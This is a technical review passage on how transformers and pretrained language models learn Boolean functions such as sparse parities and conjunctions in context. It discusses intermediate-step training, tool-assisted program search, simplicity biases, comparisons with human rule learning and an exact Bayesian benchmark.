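The theorem gives no useful guarantee for final labels alone. With three hidden positions out of 15, D is 455 and $D \ln D$ is about 2,800, which is more than the number of functions in the class. This doesn't rule out generalisation from final labels, because a learner that knew every function was a parity could run Gaussian elimination without any training functions.

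### Training sets with a missing operation

The assumption about sampling matters in practice. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training function in which one particular bit came second in the chain, although that bit still appeared at other steps. The transformer's accuracy on the removed functions was 45.6 per cent, no better than chance. When they instead removed every function that contained a particular pair of bits, accuracy on the removed functions was 96.2 per cent.

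Such a gap can exist even when the training set contains most of the class, because what matters is whether each operation appears at each step. If three hidden positions out of ten appear in increasing order, bit 5 comes second in 20 of the 120 functions, so a training set that never puts bit 5 second can still include the other 100. That is a much larger share than the 122 functions out of 6,435 that were enough for seven hidden positions.

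The idealised learner would behave the same way. It would succeed when a pair is removed, because each bit of the pair still appears at its step in other functions, so every list stays complete. It would fail when a bit is removed from the second step, because the second list would then lack that bit. A Bayesian predictor that treated the choices at different steps as independent would also behave this way.

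A learner with the more general rule that any bit can appear at any step would handle both, because it could use what it knew about the missing bit from the first or third step. The transformer seems to have learned a separate list of bits for each step, so its accuracy of over 95 per cent on held-out functions doesn't mean that it searches all the positions in the string at every step.

### Whether running XORs give away the hard part

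Writing down the running XORs requires knowing the hidden subset, and an ordinary learning problem doesn't supply them. They also remove what makes parities difficult, since combining each label with the previous one reveals the value of a single bit. With bits as ±1, a learner can find that bit's position by averaging $z_{t-1} z_t x_i$ over the examples for every position i (taking $z_0$ as 1), which is easy even for a statistical query learner. The average is exactly 1 for the right position and close to 0 for the others, with a sampling error of about 0.16 for 40 examples.

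Still, the transformer has to infer a held-out function's relevant variables from the labels in the prompt. Unlike in Index-Parity, the prompt doesn't include their positions, and unlike a teaching sequence, the random strings don't reveal them. The weights can't contain the answer either, because the function was held out of training.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn relevant variables in context and combine them in ways it has not seen before. It is not evidence that the transformer can learn a parity from final labels, which the same architecture failed to do.

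One way to separate the two abilities is to provide intermediate labels early in training and then remove them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this for one fixed parity of 16 bits out of 30. The partial results form a binary tree. The first level XORs pairs of bits, and each later level XORs pairs of results from the level before. A simplified four-layer transformer first trains with all the partial results visible. At each later stage, blanks replace half of the remaining results, the loss rises briefly, and the network learns to compute the missing level internally. By the end, it receives only the input bits and classifies every validation example correctly, although there are about 145 million possible subsets of 16 bits. Each layer's attention concentrates on the two values that feed each XOR.

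In this case the partial results guide training, and the finished network doesn't need them. The same procedure would be harder to apply in context, because each prompt has a new subset, whereas a network that has learned a fixed parity keeps the positions in its weights after the partial results disappear. If blanks replaced the running XORs in the examples, the network would have to find the subset from the final labels alone. The three-layer construction shows that a transformer could do this for Parity-(10,2), and gradually removing the running XORs during training might produce such a solution. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this.

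### Why intermediate steps help with one fixed parity

Most of the theory about intermediate steps concerns learning one fixed function in the weights. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied transformers that read a string of bits followed by the running XORs of a fixed hidden subset. They argue that limited expressive power is not the main obstacle to learning parities, and prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent the final answer without the steps.

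Their analysis shows how training finds the hidden positions when the steps are present. The network starts with uniform attention, so it sees an equal mixture of all the earlier bits. Once the current running XOR is known, only one of those bits correlates with the next running XOR, and the learning then has three phases:

1. The feedforward layer picks up the correlation, because different units respond to different values of the current XOR.
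2. This gives the attention layer a reason to put more weight on the relevant bit, until almost all of its weight is there.
3. With the right bit isolated, the feedforward layer learns to combine it with the current XOR.

Without the steps, phase 1 can't begin, because no single bit correlates with the label.

Wen and colleagues prove that with running XORs, a number of examples nearly proportional to n is enough for a range of subset sizes that grows with n. Without running XORs, they prove that the number must grow exponentially with k if training uses much less memory than about nk bits. In their experiments on 30-bit strings with a four-layer transformer, the number of examples needed before perfect validation accuracy also grew exponentially with k without running XORs and about linearly with them. But the lower bound doesn't explain this result, because nk is only 90 with three hidden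 bits and a four-layer transformer has far more memory than that. The proof of fast learning also covers only the simplified one-layer network. The attention patterns support the proof's mechanism more directly, since attention became concentrated at about the same time as accuracy jumped, both with and without running XORs.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits when the model writes out the intermediate steps. The final label depends on every bit, but each step is the XOR of only two values. The bound adds a positive result to the work of Hahn and Rofin, who show that the loss landscape for parity is very steep but don't prove that intermediate steps make learning easy.

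The benefit also depends on whether the model is given correct intermediate steps during training or must produce its own. In teacher forcing, the model predicts each step from the correct previous steps, even if it would have got them wrong. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer trained this way can learn a fixed sparse parity in a single gradient update. When the model must build on its own outputs, it can still learn efficiently if it can use extra data to check the intermediate steps.

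*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the model generates. The string 01100 from the table above shows the difference. Its correct running XORs are 1, 0, 0. If the model wrongly writes 0 first, the correct XOR of that 0 with $x_3 = 1$ is 1.

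- Supervised fine-tuning with teacher forcing puts the correct 1 in place of the wrong 0 before the model predicts the second value, so the target of 0 is appropriate.
- Reinforcement learning with a reward for every step keeps the wrong 0 and rewards the model for continuing correctly from it, with a 1.
- Supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing also keeps the wrong 0, but still uses 0 as the target for the second value, so it penalises a correct XOR.

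In the first two cases, every step gets useful feedback from the start, so the model can learn the whole chain at once. In the third, a step gets useful feedback only after the model has learned the earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues prove that their transformer needs a single gradient update with step-by-step rewards, but one update per step under supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing. A reward for the final answer alone gives a parity learner almost no information about the hidden subset. Lyu and colleagues conclude that comparisons between the two training methods should account for how much feedback each step receives.

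The same analysis covers the AND and the OR of k bits. It uses a one-layer transformer with a mask that restricts each step to the values from the previous step. Lyu and colleagues present this mask as a stand-in for what a model might learn in pretraining. The mask supplies part of the structure in advance, so the network only has to find the right inputs among those the mask allows.

The order of the training tasks can compensate for the lack of rewards for individual steps in reinforcement learning. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang et al., 2026) splits each step of a parity into two actions, choosing a position and then XORing its bit with the current value. If the model starts by choosing almost uniformly among n positions, its chance of generating a whole correct chain of k steps is on the order of $1/n^{k+1}$, where the extra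 factor comes from having to stop at the right point. For 15 bits and three steps, that is roughly one attempt in 50,000.

Bu and colleagues consider two ways to make the early tasks easier. Training can start with short chains and add a step at a time, or start with most of a correct chain already written and gradually provide less of it. Each stage is then only moderately harder than what the model can already do, with a success rate on the order of 1/n. They prove that both curricula reduce the number of samples from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. The proof assumes that the starting model gives comparable probabilities to all the permitted positions. If it almost never chose one of the hidden positions, the stage that needed it would remain difficult.

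## Pretrained language models given bit strings

The transformers in the earlier sections were trained on Boolean functions before they were tested. A pretrained language model has been trained mostly on text, and no experimenter chose a class of functions for it to learn. When it labels bit strings, its accuracy depends both on how well it uses the examples and on which rules its pretraining makes it likely to apply.

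### GPT-2 with frozen weights

In 2023, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced its first and last layers and kept the remaining weights fixed. At the input, a small feedforward network turned each bit string into a single vector, and at the output another network turned the model's final vector into a label. They trained only these two networks, on the usual kind of prompt. For comparison, they did the same with a network of the same design whose frozen weights were random.

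On conjunctions and disjunctions, the frozen GPT-2 beat the nearest-neighbour baseline but was much less accurate than a fully trained transformer, which is almost always right on these classes. The random network did little better than chance. The new input network processes one string at a time, so it can't compare examples or find which variables matter in a particular prompt. The frozen layers have to do that, which suggests that pretraining on text gives a model some general ability to compare items in its prompt.

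Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained the new layers on the nearest-neighbour task. After the first 20 strings, which had random labels, GPT-2 got almost all of the remaining 80 labels right. To find out how, they looked for attention heads that pick out the closest earlier example. For string k, that example is number

$$j(k) = \arg\max_{i<k} \frac{x_i \cdot x_k}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_k\|}$$

A head's score is the share of its attention that goes from string k to the label of string j(k), averaged over the last 40 of the 80 strings in each of 100 prompts. Bhattamishra and colleagues call a head with a score above 0.5 a nearest-neighbour head and found eight to ten in each of several runs. A head with uniform attention would score below 0.02, so chance can't explain scores above 0.5.

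These heads resemble induction heads, which copy what follows a matching item. Each string in these prompts comes just before its label, so if the new input network gives similar strings similar vectors, an induction head will copy the label of a similar string. Pretraining may therefore have taught GPT-2 only to match items, while the new input network adapted this ability to bit strings.

The heads' scores come from the nearest-neighbour task, so they show what the frozen layers can do, but not what they do on conjunctions. GPT-2 beats the baseline on conjunctions, so it must do more than copy the label of the closest string. It could be taking a weighted vote over many similar strings or eliminating some of the irrelevant variables. Switching off the eight to ten heads while the model labels conjunctions would show how much it relies on them.

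### Raw bits in a prompt

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B with ordinary text prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction to learn the underlying Boolean function, a list of labelled strings with spaces between the bits, and a final unlabelled string. The strings had 5, 7 or 15 bits, and the number of examples rose in steps of five, to just under 50 for 5 and 7 bits and just under 100 for 15 bits. Because of the cost, they tested the OpenAI models on only 100 functions per condition, compared with 1,000 for LLaMA-2. An accuracy of 80 per cent measured on 100 functions has a standard error of four percentage points.

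On conjunctions and majorities, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B all matched or beat the nearest-neighbour baseline for strings of up to seven bits. At 15 bits, GPT-4 did best, slightly beating the baseline. LLaMA-2-70B performed about as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Smaller LLaMA models did worse but still learned something, while GPT-2, prompted the same way, failed even with five bits. On parities, Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the models as better than random and comparable to nearest neighbour.

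The results on short strings are weak evidence of learning, because random strings of five or seven bits often repeat. The table gives the chance that the query already appears in the prompt. The last column gives the accuracy that copying the label of the closest example achieves on parities.

| Bits | Possible strings | Examples | Query already in the prompt | Copying the closest label, all parities |
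|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 45 | 76% | 88% |
| 7 | 128 | 45 | 30% | 65% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 95 | 0.3% | 50% |

For parities, copying an earlier example's label works only when that example matches the query exactly. Any two different strings have the same label under exactly half of all parities, so a near match gives no information about the query's label. A language model could therefore score well above 50 per cent on short strings by finding an earlier copy of the query, without learning anything about the hidden subset. Bhattamishra and colleagues say nearest neighbour succeeds because a close string usually agrees with the query on the relevant bits. That holds for sparse parities, but their plots are for the class of all parities. An optimal learner for that class needs only about 12 examples for five-bit strings, 14 for seven bits and 22 for fifteen.

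Holding the models to that standard would be unfair, because they aren't told that the rule is a parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that there are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions on seven bits, and the prompt doesn't rule most of them out in advance. The nearest-neighbour baseline doesn't use the function class either, so it is a fairer comparison but also an easy one to beat.

### Hidden parities with reasoning and code

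Later models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some can run code. Either ability could in principle let a model carry out Gaussian elimination or a search over subsets step by step, instead of finding the rule in one pass through the network. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this on strings of 100 bits with 200 labelled examples. The hidden rules included the parity of three random positions, of ten random positions, of the first 50 bits and of all 100 bits. The last two have no random subset to find.

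They used two methods. In direct labelling, the prompt contains all 200 examples and the model labels new strings. In LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), the model sees 100 examples and writes up to five Python programs. A separate procedure runs each program on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The table shows accuracy on new strings, in per cent.

| Model and method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | 3 hidden bits | 10 hidden bits |
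|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three open models, labels, no tools | 53 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, labels, no tools | 82 | 66 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, labels, with tools | 99 | 88 | 75 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, labels, with tools | 48 | 54 | 50 | 45 |
| OLMo-3-32B, programs, no tools | 100 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, programs, no tools | 100 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
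| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With tools, both GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that were always right on both hidden parities. Transformers trained from scratch stay at chance on a much smaller version of this task. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, and a computer can check them all in moments. For ten bits there are about 17 trillion, too many to check in practice, so a program needs a better method.

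Gaussian elimination is such a method, and 100 examples are nearly always enough for it. They give 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which have at most four solutions in more than 99 per cent of cases if the strings are random. A wrong solution would typically involve about 50 bits, so the correct one, which involves only ten, is easy to identify, and the other 100 examples would confirm it. In a reasoning trace that Singhal and colleagues publish for this task, the model treats the examples as a system of linear equations modulo 2.

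Without tools, GPT-5 Thinking stayed at chance on both hidden parities, whether it gave labels or wrote programs. Eliminating 100 variables takes several hundred thousand single-bit operations, far too many to write out reliably, so this result doesn't show that the model can't recognise a parity or doesn't know the algorithm. Parity-(10,2) would be a fairer test of written reasoning. It has 45 candidate pairs, and it takes two random examples on average to rule out a wrong pair, so a model could finish the search in about 90 checks.

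### Parity of the whole string

A good score on "parity" may not show that a model can find relevant variables, as the first column of the table illustrates. When the label is the parity of the whole string, there is no hidden subset, so the learner only has to guess one familiar rule. A hundred labels are more than enough to confirm that guess. GPT-5 Thinking and OLMo-3-32B both wrote a correct program for this task without tools, but neither found a hidden subset. Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) also tests parity of the whole string, so its results don't show whether a model can find relevant variables.

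Applying the rule is a separate difficulty from finding it. GPT-5 Thinking wrote a perfect program for the parity of all bits but got only 82 per cent of the labels right when it had to give them directly without tools. It may have found the right rule and then miscounted the 1s in some strings, since miscounting by one flips the answer. A program avoids this because the computer does the counting.

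The parity of the first 50 bits is an intermediate case. The rule is the same in every run and can be stated in a few words, but GPT-5 Thinking's programs performed at chance without tools and perfectly with them. A model with tools can test its guesses on the examples and discard those that fail, instead of having to choose a handful of programs without running them.

### Labels or programs

Singhal and colleagues conclude that direct prompting uses "the wrong output space", because a model can produce a label without finding an explicit rule. The Gemini results support this. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro found both hidden parities when it wrote programs, but its direct labels were no better than chance.

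For GPT-5 Thinking, the gap could have a simpler cause. Suppose that each time it labels a string, it either finds the hidden subset or guesses. An accuracy of 75 per cent would then mean that it finds the subset half the time. If each of five programs also had a 50 per cent chance of being right, at least one would be right 97 per cent of the time, and testing them on the 100 held-out examples would identify it. Much of the improvement from 75 to 100 per cent could therefore come from repeated attempts and checking. Giving the direct method five attempts with the same check would show whether it does.

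Singhal and colleagues also trained models on the 200 examples of each task, which is learning in the weights. On the hidden parities, the fine-tuned models stayed between 50 and 51 per cent. Even with 100,000 examples of a ten-bit parity on 20-bit strings, a small language model fitted every training label but got only 53.9 per cent of new strings right. To explain such failures, they prove that gradient descent needs a number of examples of order

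$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{2^b}$$

where N is the number of candidate parities and b is the number of bits used to store each example's gradient entry. For ten bits out of 100, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 4.2 million. Ignoring constants, the bound requires about 16,000 examples at 8-bit precision but less than one at 32-bit precision. As with the earlier statistical query bounds, it therefore can't explain why training fails at ordinary precision.

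Singhal and colleagues also tested shorter strings, but the direct labels they report for these come from open models of about 30 billion parameters. On 20-bit strings with three hidden bits, the best of these models reached 54 per cent, about the same as the nearest-neighbour baseline on Parity-(20,3). The comparison doesn't include GPT-5 Thinking, so it doesn't show what written reasoning alone can do on 20-bit strings. GPT-5 has also since had successors. Tests of current models are hard to find for random juntas, which would require the model to identify both the relevant variables and the truth table.

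### Which rule a model prefers

When several rules fit the examples, the model's answer shows which rule it uses. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 examples in which the label equalled both the first bit and the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed the first-bit rule.

The two rules agree on exactly half of all strings. If a prompt's examples all come from that half, they fit both rules, and the model's answer to a query from the other half shows which rule it follows.

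Deora and colleagues explain the preference by a Bayesian version of Occam's razor. A more complex class contains more functions, so each of them gets a smaller share of the class's prior probability. Strings of n bits allow n single-bit rules but $\binom{n}{3}$ majorities of three. If both classes start with the same total probability, and one rule from each fits the examples, the odds in favour of the single bit are

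$$\frac{\binom{n}{3}}{n} = \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

These odds are only 2 to 1 for five bits but about 30 to 1 for fifteen. If GPT-4's preference comes from this kind of weighting, it should be much weaker on short strings. A preference that is just as strong at five bits would need another explanation, such as a stronger prior for simple rules or a tendency to focus on the first bit.

The averaging estimator, a cruder method, could also favour the single bit. In examples that fit both rules, the first bit always matches the label, while each of the three majority bits has a correlation of 1/2 with it. The estimator would therefore give the first bit twice the weight of each of the others. It would follow the first bit against a two-to-one majority, but follow the majority when all three of its bits disagree with the first bit. Queries where all three disagree would therefore distinguish a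 learner that has chosen the simpler rule from one that only adds up correlations.

Deora and colleagues saw a similar preference in transformers they trained on Markov chains, some of which depended on only the last symbol and others on the last three. The longer-memory class can reproduce every chain in the simpler class, so a model could always use statistics over three symbols, but the trained transformers used statistics over one symbol on sequences from the simpler chains. The Bayesian explanation makes a definite prediction for these models because they were trained on both classes in known proportions. It is harder to test on GPT-4, whose prior over Boolean rules is unknown.

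Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) find that language models are less accurate on concepts with higher Boolean complexity, meaning concepts whose shortest logical formula is longer. People are also known to find such concepts harder to learn.

### Comparison with human rule learning

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared language models with people, using data from an earlier experiment. The participants had to work out the rule for which objects an invented word such as "wudsy" described. The objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. The language models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of seeing pictures. For each rule, a participant or model labelled about 75 objects in 25 small sets and was then given the correct labels after each set.

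Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on an object's own attributes, combined with "and", "or", "not" and "xor". The rest also depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object". The table gives percentage accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |
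| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7 | 69.7 |
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |

On rules about single objects, GPT-4 was more accurate than the average participant. But there are only 27 possible objects, and if they appear at random, about nine in ten of those in the last quarter have appeared before. A learner that remembered every label and guessed on new objects would score about 95 per cent, more than the participants did. GPT-4's accuracy was 25 points lower on rules about the whole set, where remembering labels doesn't work because the same object can be "wudsy" in one set and not in another. Those rules are also more complex, so the drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on remembered labels.

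In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before giving labels. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time. Its final stated rule fitted every example for 44.1 per cent of the single-object rules, compared with 82.4 per cent for a Bayesian model that searches over logical formulas. GPT-4's accuracy on the last quarter fell to 93.4 per cent when it had to state its rules, so it may have labelled examples using information that its stated rules left out.

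GPT-4 did particularly badly on the XOR rules. For "circle xor blue", which covers any object that is a circle or blue but not both, its final rule was "large green or medium yellow circle", which correctly labelled 71 per cent of the objects GPT-4 had been shown. Its final rules for the other two XOR examples that Loo and colleagues list fitted 74 and 53 per cent. The Bayesian model fitted all three perfectly, but its designers had given it "if and only if", the negation of XOR, as a basic operation.

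These XOR rules are easier in one respect than the XOR of two random bits. Only a third of the objects are circles and a third are blue, so circles are more likely than other objects to fit the rule. Calling every circle "wudsy" and nothing else would be right 67 per cent of the time, whereas guessing the XOR of two random bits from one of them would be right 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4's stated rule did only slightly better than the circle strategy.

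GPT-4 labelled objects under these rules much better than it described the rules. In the first experiment, its accuracy averaged 98.7 per cent over 34 rules, so even if all its errors had been on the three XOR rules, it would have labelled about 85 per cent of those objects correctly. The gap between labelling and description could arise because the model remembered earlier labels or because it used a rule that it couldn't put into words. Testing it on new objects would help to distinguish these explanations. The model's descriptions can't be compared with people's, because the original experimenters found their participants' descriptions too vague to analyse.

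### An exact Bayesian standard for bit-string programs

None of these experiments measures how far a language model's predictions are from the best possible ones. Accuracy uses only the model's top answer, while the optimal learner assigns a probability to every answer. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) calculates those probabilities exactly for a large set of small programs and compares them with the models' own.

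The programs run on a machine with a tape of bits and five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, start a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1, and end the loop. For example, a four-instruction program that repeats "flip, then move right" turns a run of 1s at the start of the tape into 0s. Ozelim and Zenil enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs a higher prior probability. The exact predictor is optimal for this prior.

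These programs differ from the Boolean functions in the earlier sections, because a program outputs a whole string instead of one label and there are no hidden parities or juntas to find. The models faced two kinds of task:

- In induction, the prompt shows up to eight inputs with the hidden program's outputs, and the model predicts the output for a new input.
- In continuation, the prompt reveals one output a bit at a time, and the model predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end of the string.

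Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 model set-ups, many of them the same model at different numerical precisions. They could get probabilities from 81 of these, covering 46 different models. To compare a model's probabilities Q with the exact ones P, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

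where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In bits, the result lies between 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then rescaled it so that the exact predictor scores 1 and the worst possible predictor scores 0. A score of 0.5 belongs to a simple baseline that always gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability.

Of the 46 models, 45 scored below this baseline, although some gave the correct answer on up to 92 per cent of the induction tasks. GPT-5.6 was right 86 per cent of the time but scored 0.33. The two measures can differ this much because a model can rank the correct answer first but give it the wrong probability. After eight examples, the exact predictor gives the true answer an average probability of 0.999, while the models give it 0.58. If a model gave the remaining 0.42 to a single wrong answer, its top answer would still be right, but its divergence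 would be about 0.25 bits.

### How much the Bayesian score shows

Ozelim and Zenil give several reasons for caution in interpreting the low scores. A model can tell from the prompt that a fixed program produced the outputs, but the prompt doesn't describe the machine or its prior. The model could therefore make sensible guesses about ordinary programs and still differ from the exact predictor.

The exact predictor is also optimal only for programs drawn from its prior, whereas Ozelim and Zenil selected tasks to balance output length and difficulty. Every continuation task has an output of at least three bits, so none can end at the first two positions, where the predictor gives stopping a substantial probability. On the selected tasks, the predictor's average loss is 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for a baseline that assigns equal probabilities, and 39 of 80 model set-ups also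 do better than the predictor. A low score therefore shows that a model's predictions differ from the predictor's, but not that they are worse.

In continuation, 89 per cent of the disagreement is about when the string ends. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 set-ups were still below the corresponding baseline, but the gap was about a third as large. The ranking of the models also changed almost completely. Comparisons between models on the full score, including the finding that larger models score no better, therefore mainly reflect the models' predictions of when strings end.

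The answers on the induction tasks don't have this problem, and they show differences that a different prior would have trouble explaining:

| | Exact predictor | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after eight examples | 100% | 62% on average |
| Correct answers lost, for each one gained | 1 in 9 | about 1 in 2 |
| Solved at some point but wrong after eight examples | none | 24% |
| Answer flips when every bit in the task flips | always | 52% for the median model |

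A Bayesian learner can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when new examples eliminate wrong programs that happened to give the right output for the query, and another wrong program then determines the prediction. But correct examples never lower the probability of the true program, and once the remaining programs agree on the query, the answer can't change again. The exact predictor switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 46 times, always after the first or second example, and later recovered the correct answer every time. The language models kept making such switches as examples accumulated, which is consistent with a method that doesn't track which rules remain possible.

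The errors suggest copying, since 41 per cent of the wrong answers across all prompt lengths exactly repeated an output from the prompt, and 70 per cent did after eight examples. The last row of the table is also hard to explain by a learned rule. A model that has found the rule should also find the mirrored one when the 0s and 1s are swapped. However, a prior that favours 0s over 1s could break this symmetry, so the row is weaker evidence than the lost answers.

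How a provider runs a model also affects its accuracy. Ozelim and Zenil ran the same gemma-4 model on their own computers and through Google's service, with the same prompts and no random sampling. It got 47 per cent of the answers right in one case and 18 per cent in the other, and only 18 per cent of the outputs were identical. A single accuracy figure for a prompted language model may therefore reflect the software around the model as much as how the model learns.

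Ozelim and Zenil propose repeating their test with prompts that describe the machine, the prior and how they selected the tasks. Boolean classes would make this much easier. A prompt could state in one sentence that the label is the XOR of two of the ten bits, with every pair equally likely, and the exact predictor would need to track only 45 candidates. A departure from the optimal probabilities could then no longer come from a different prior over rules.
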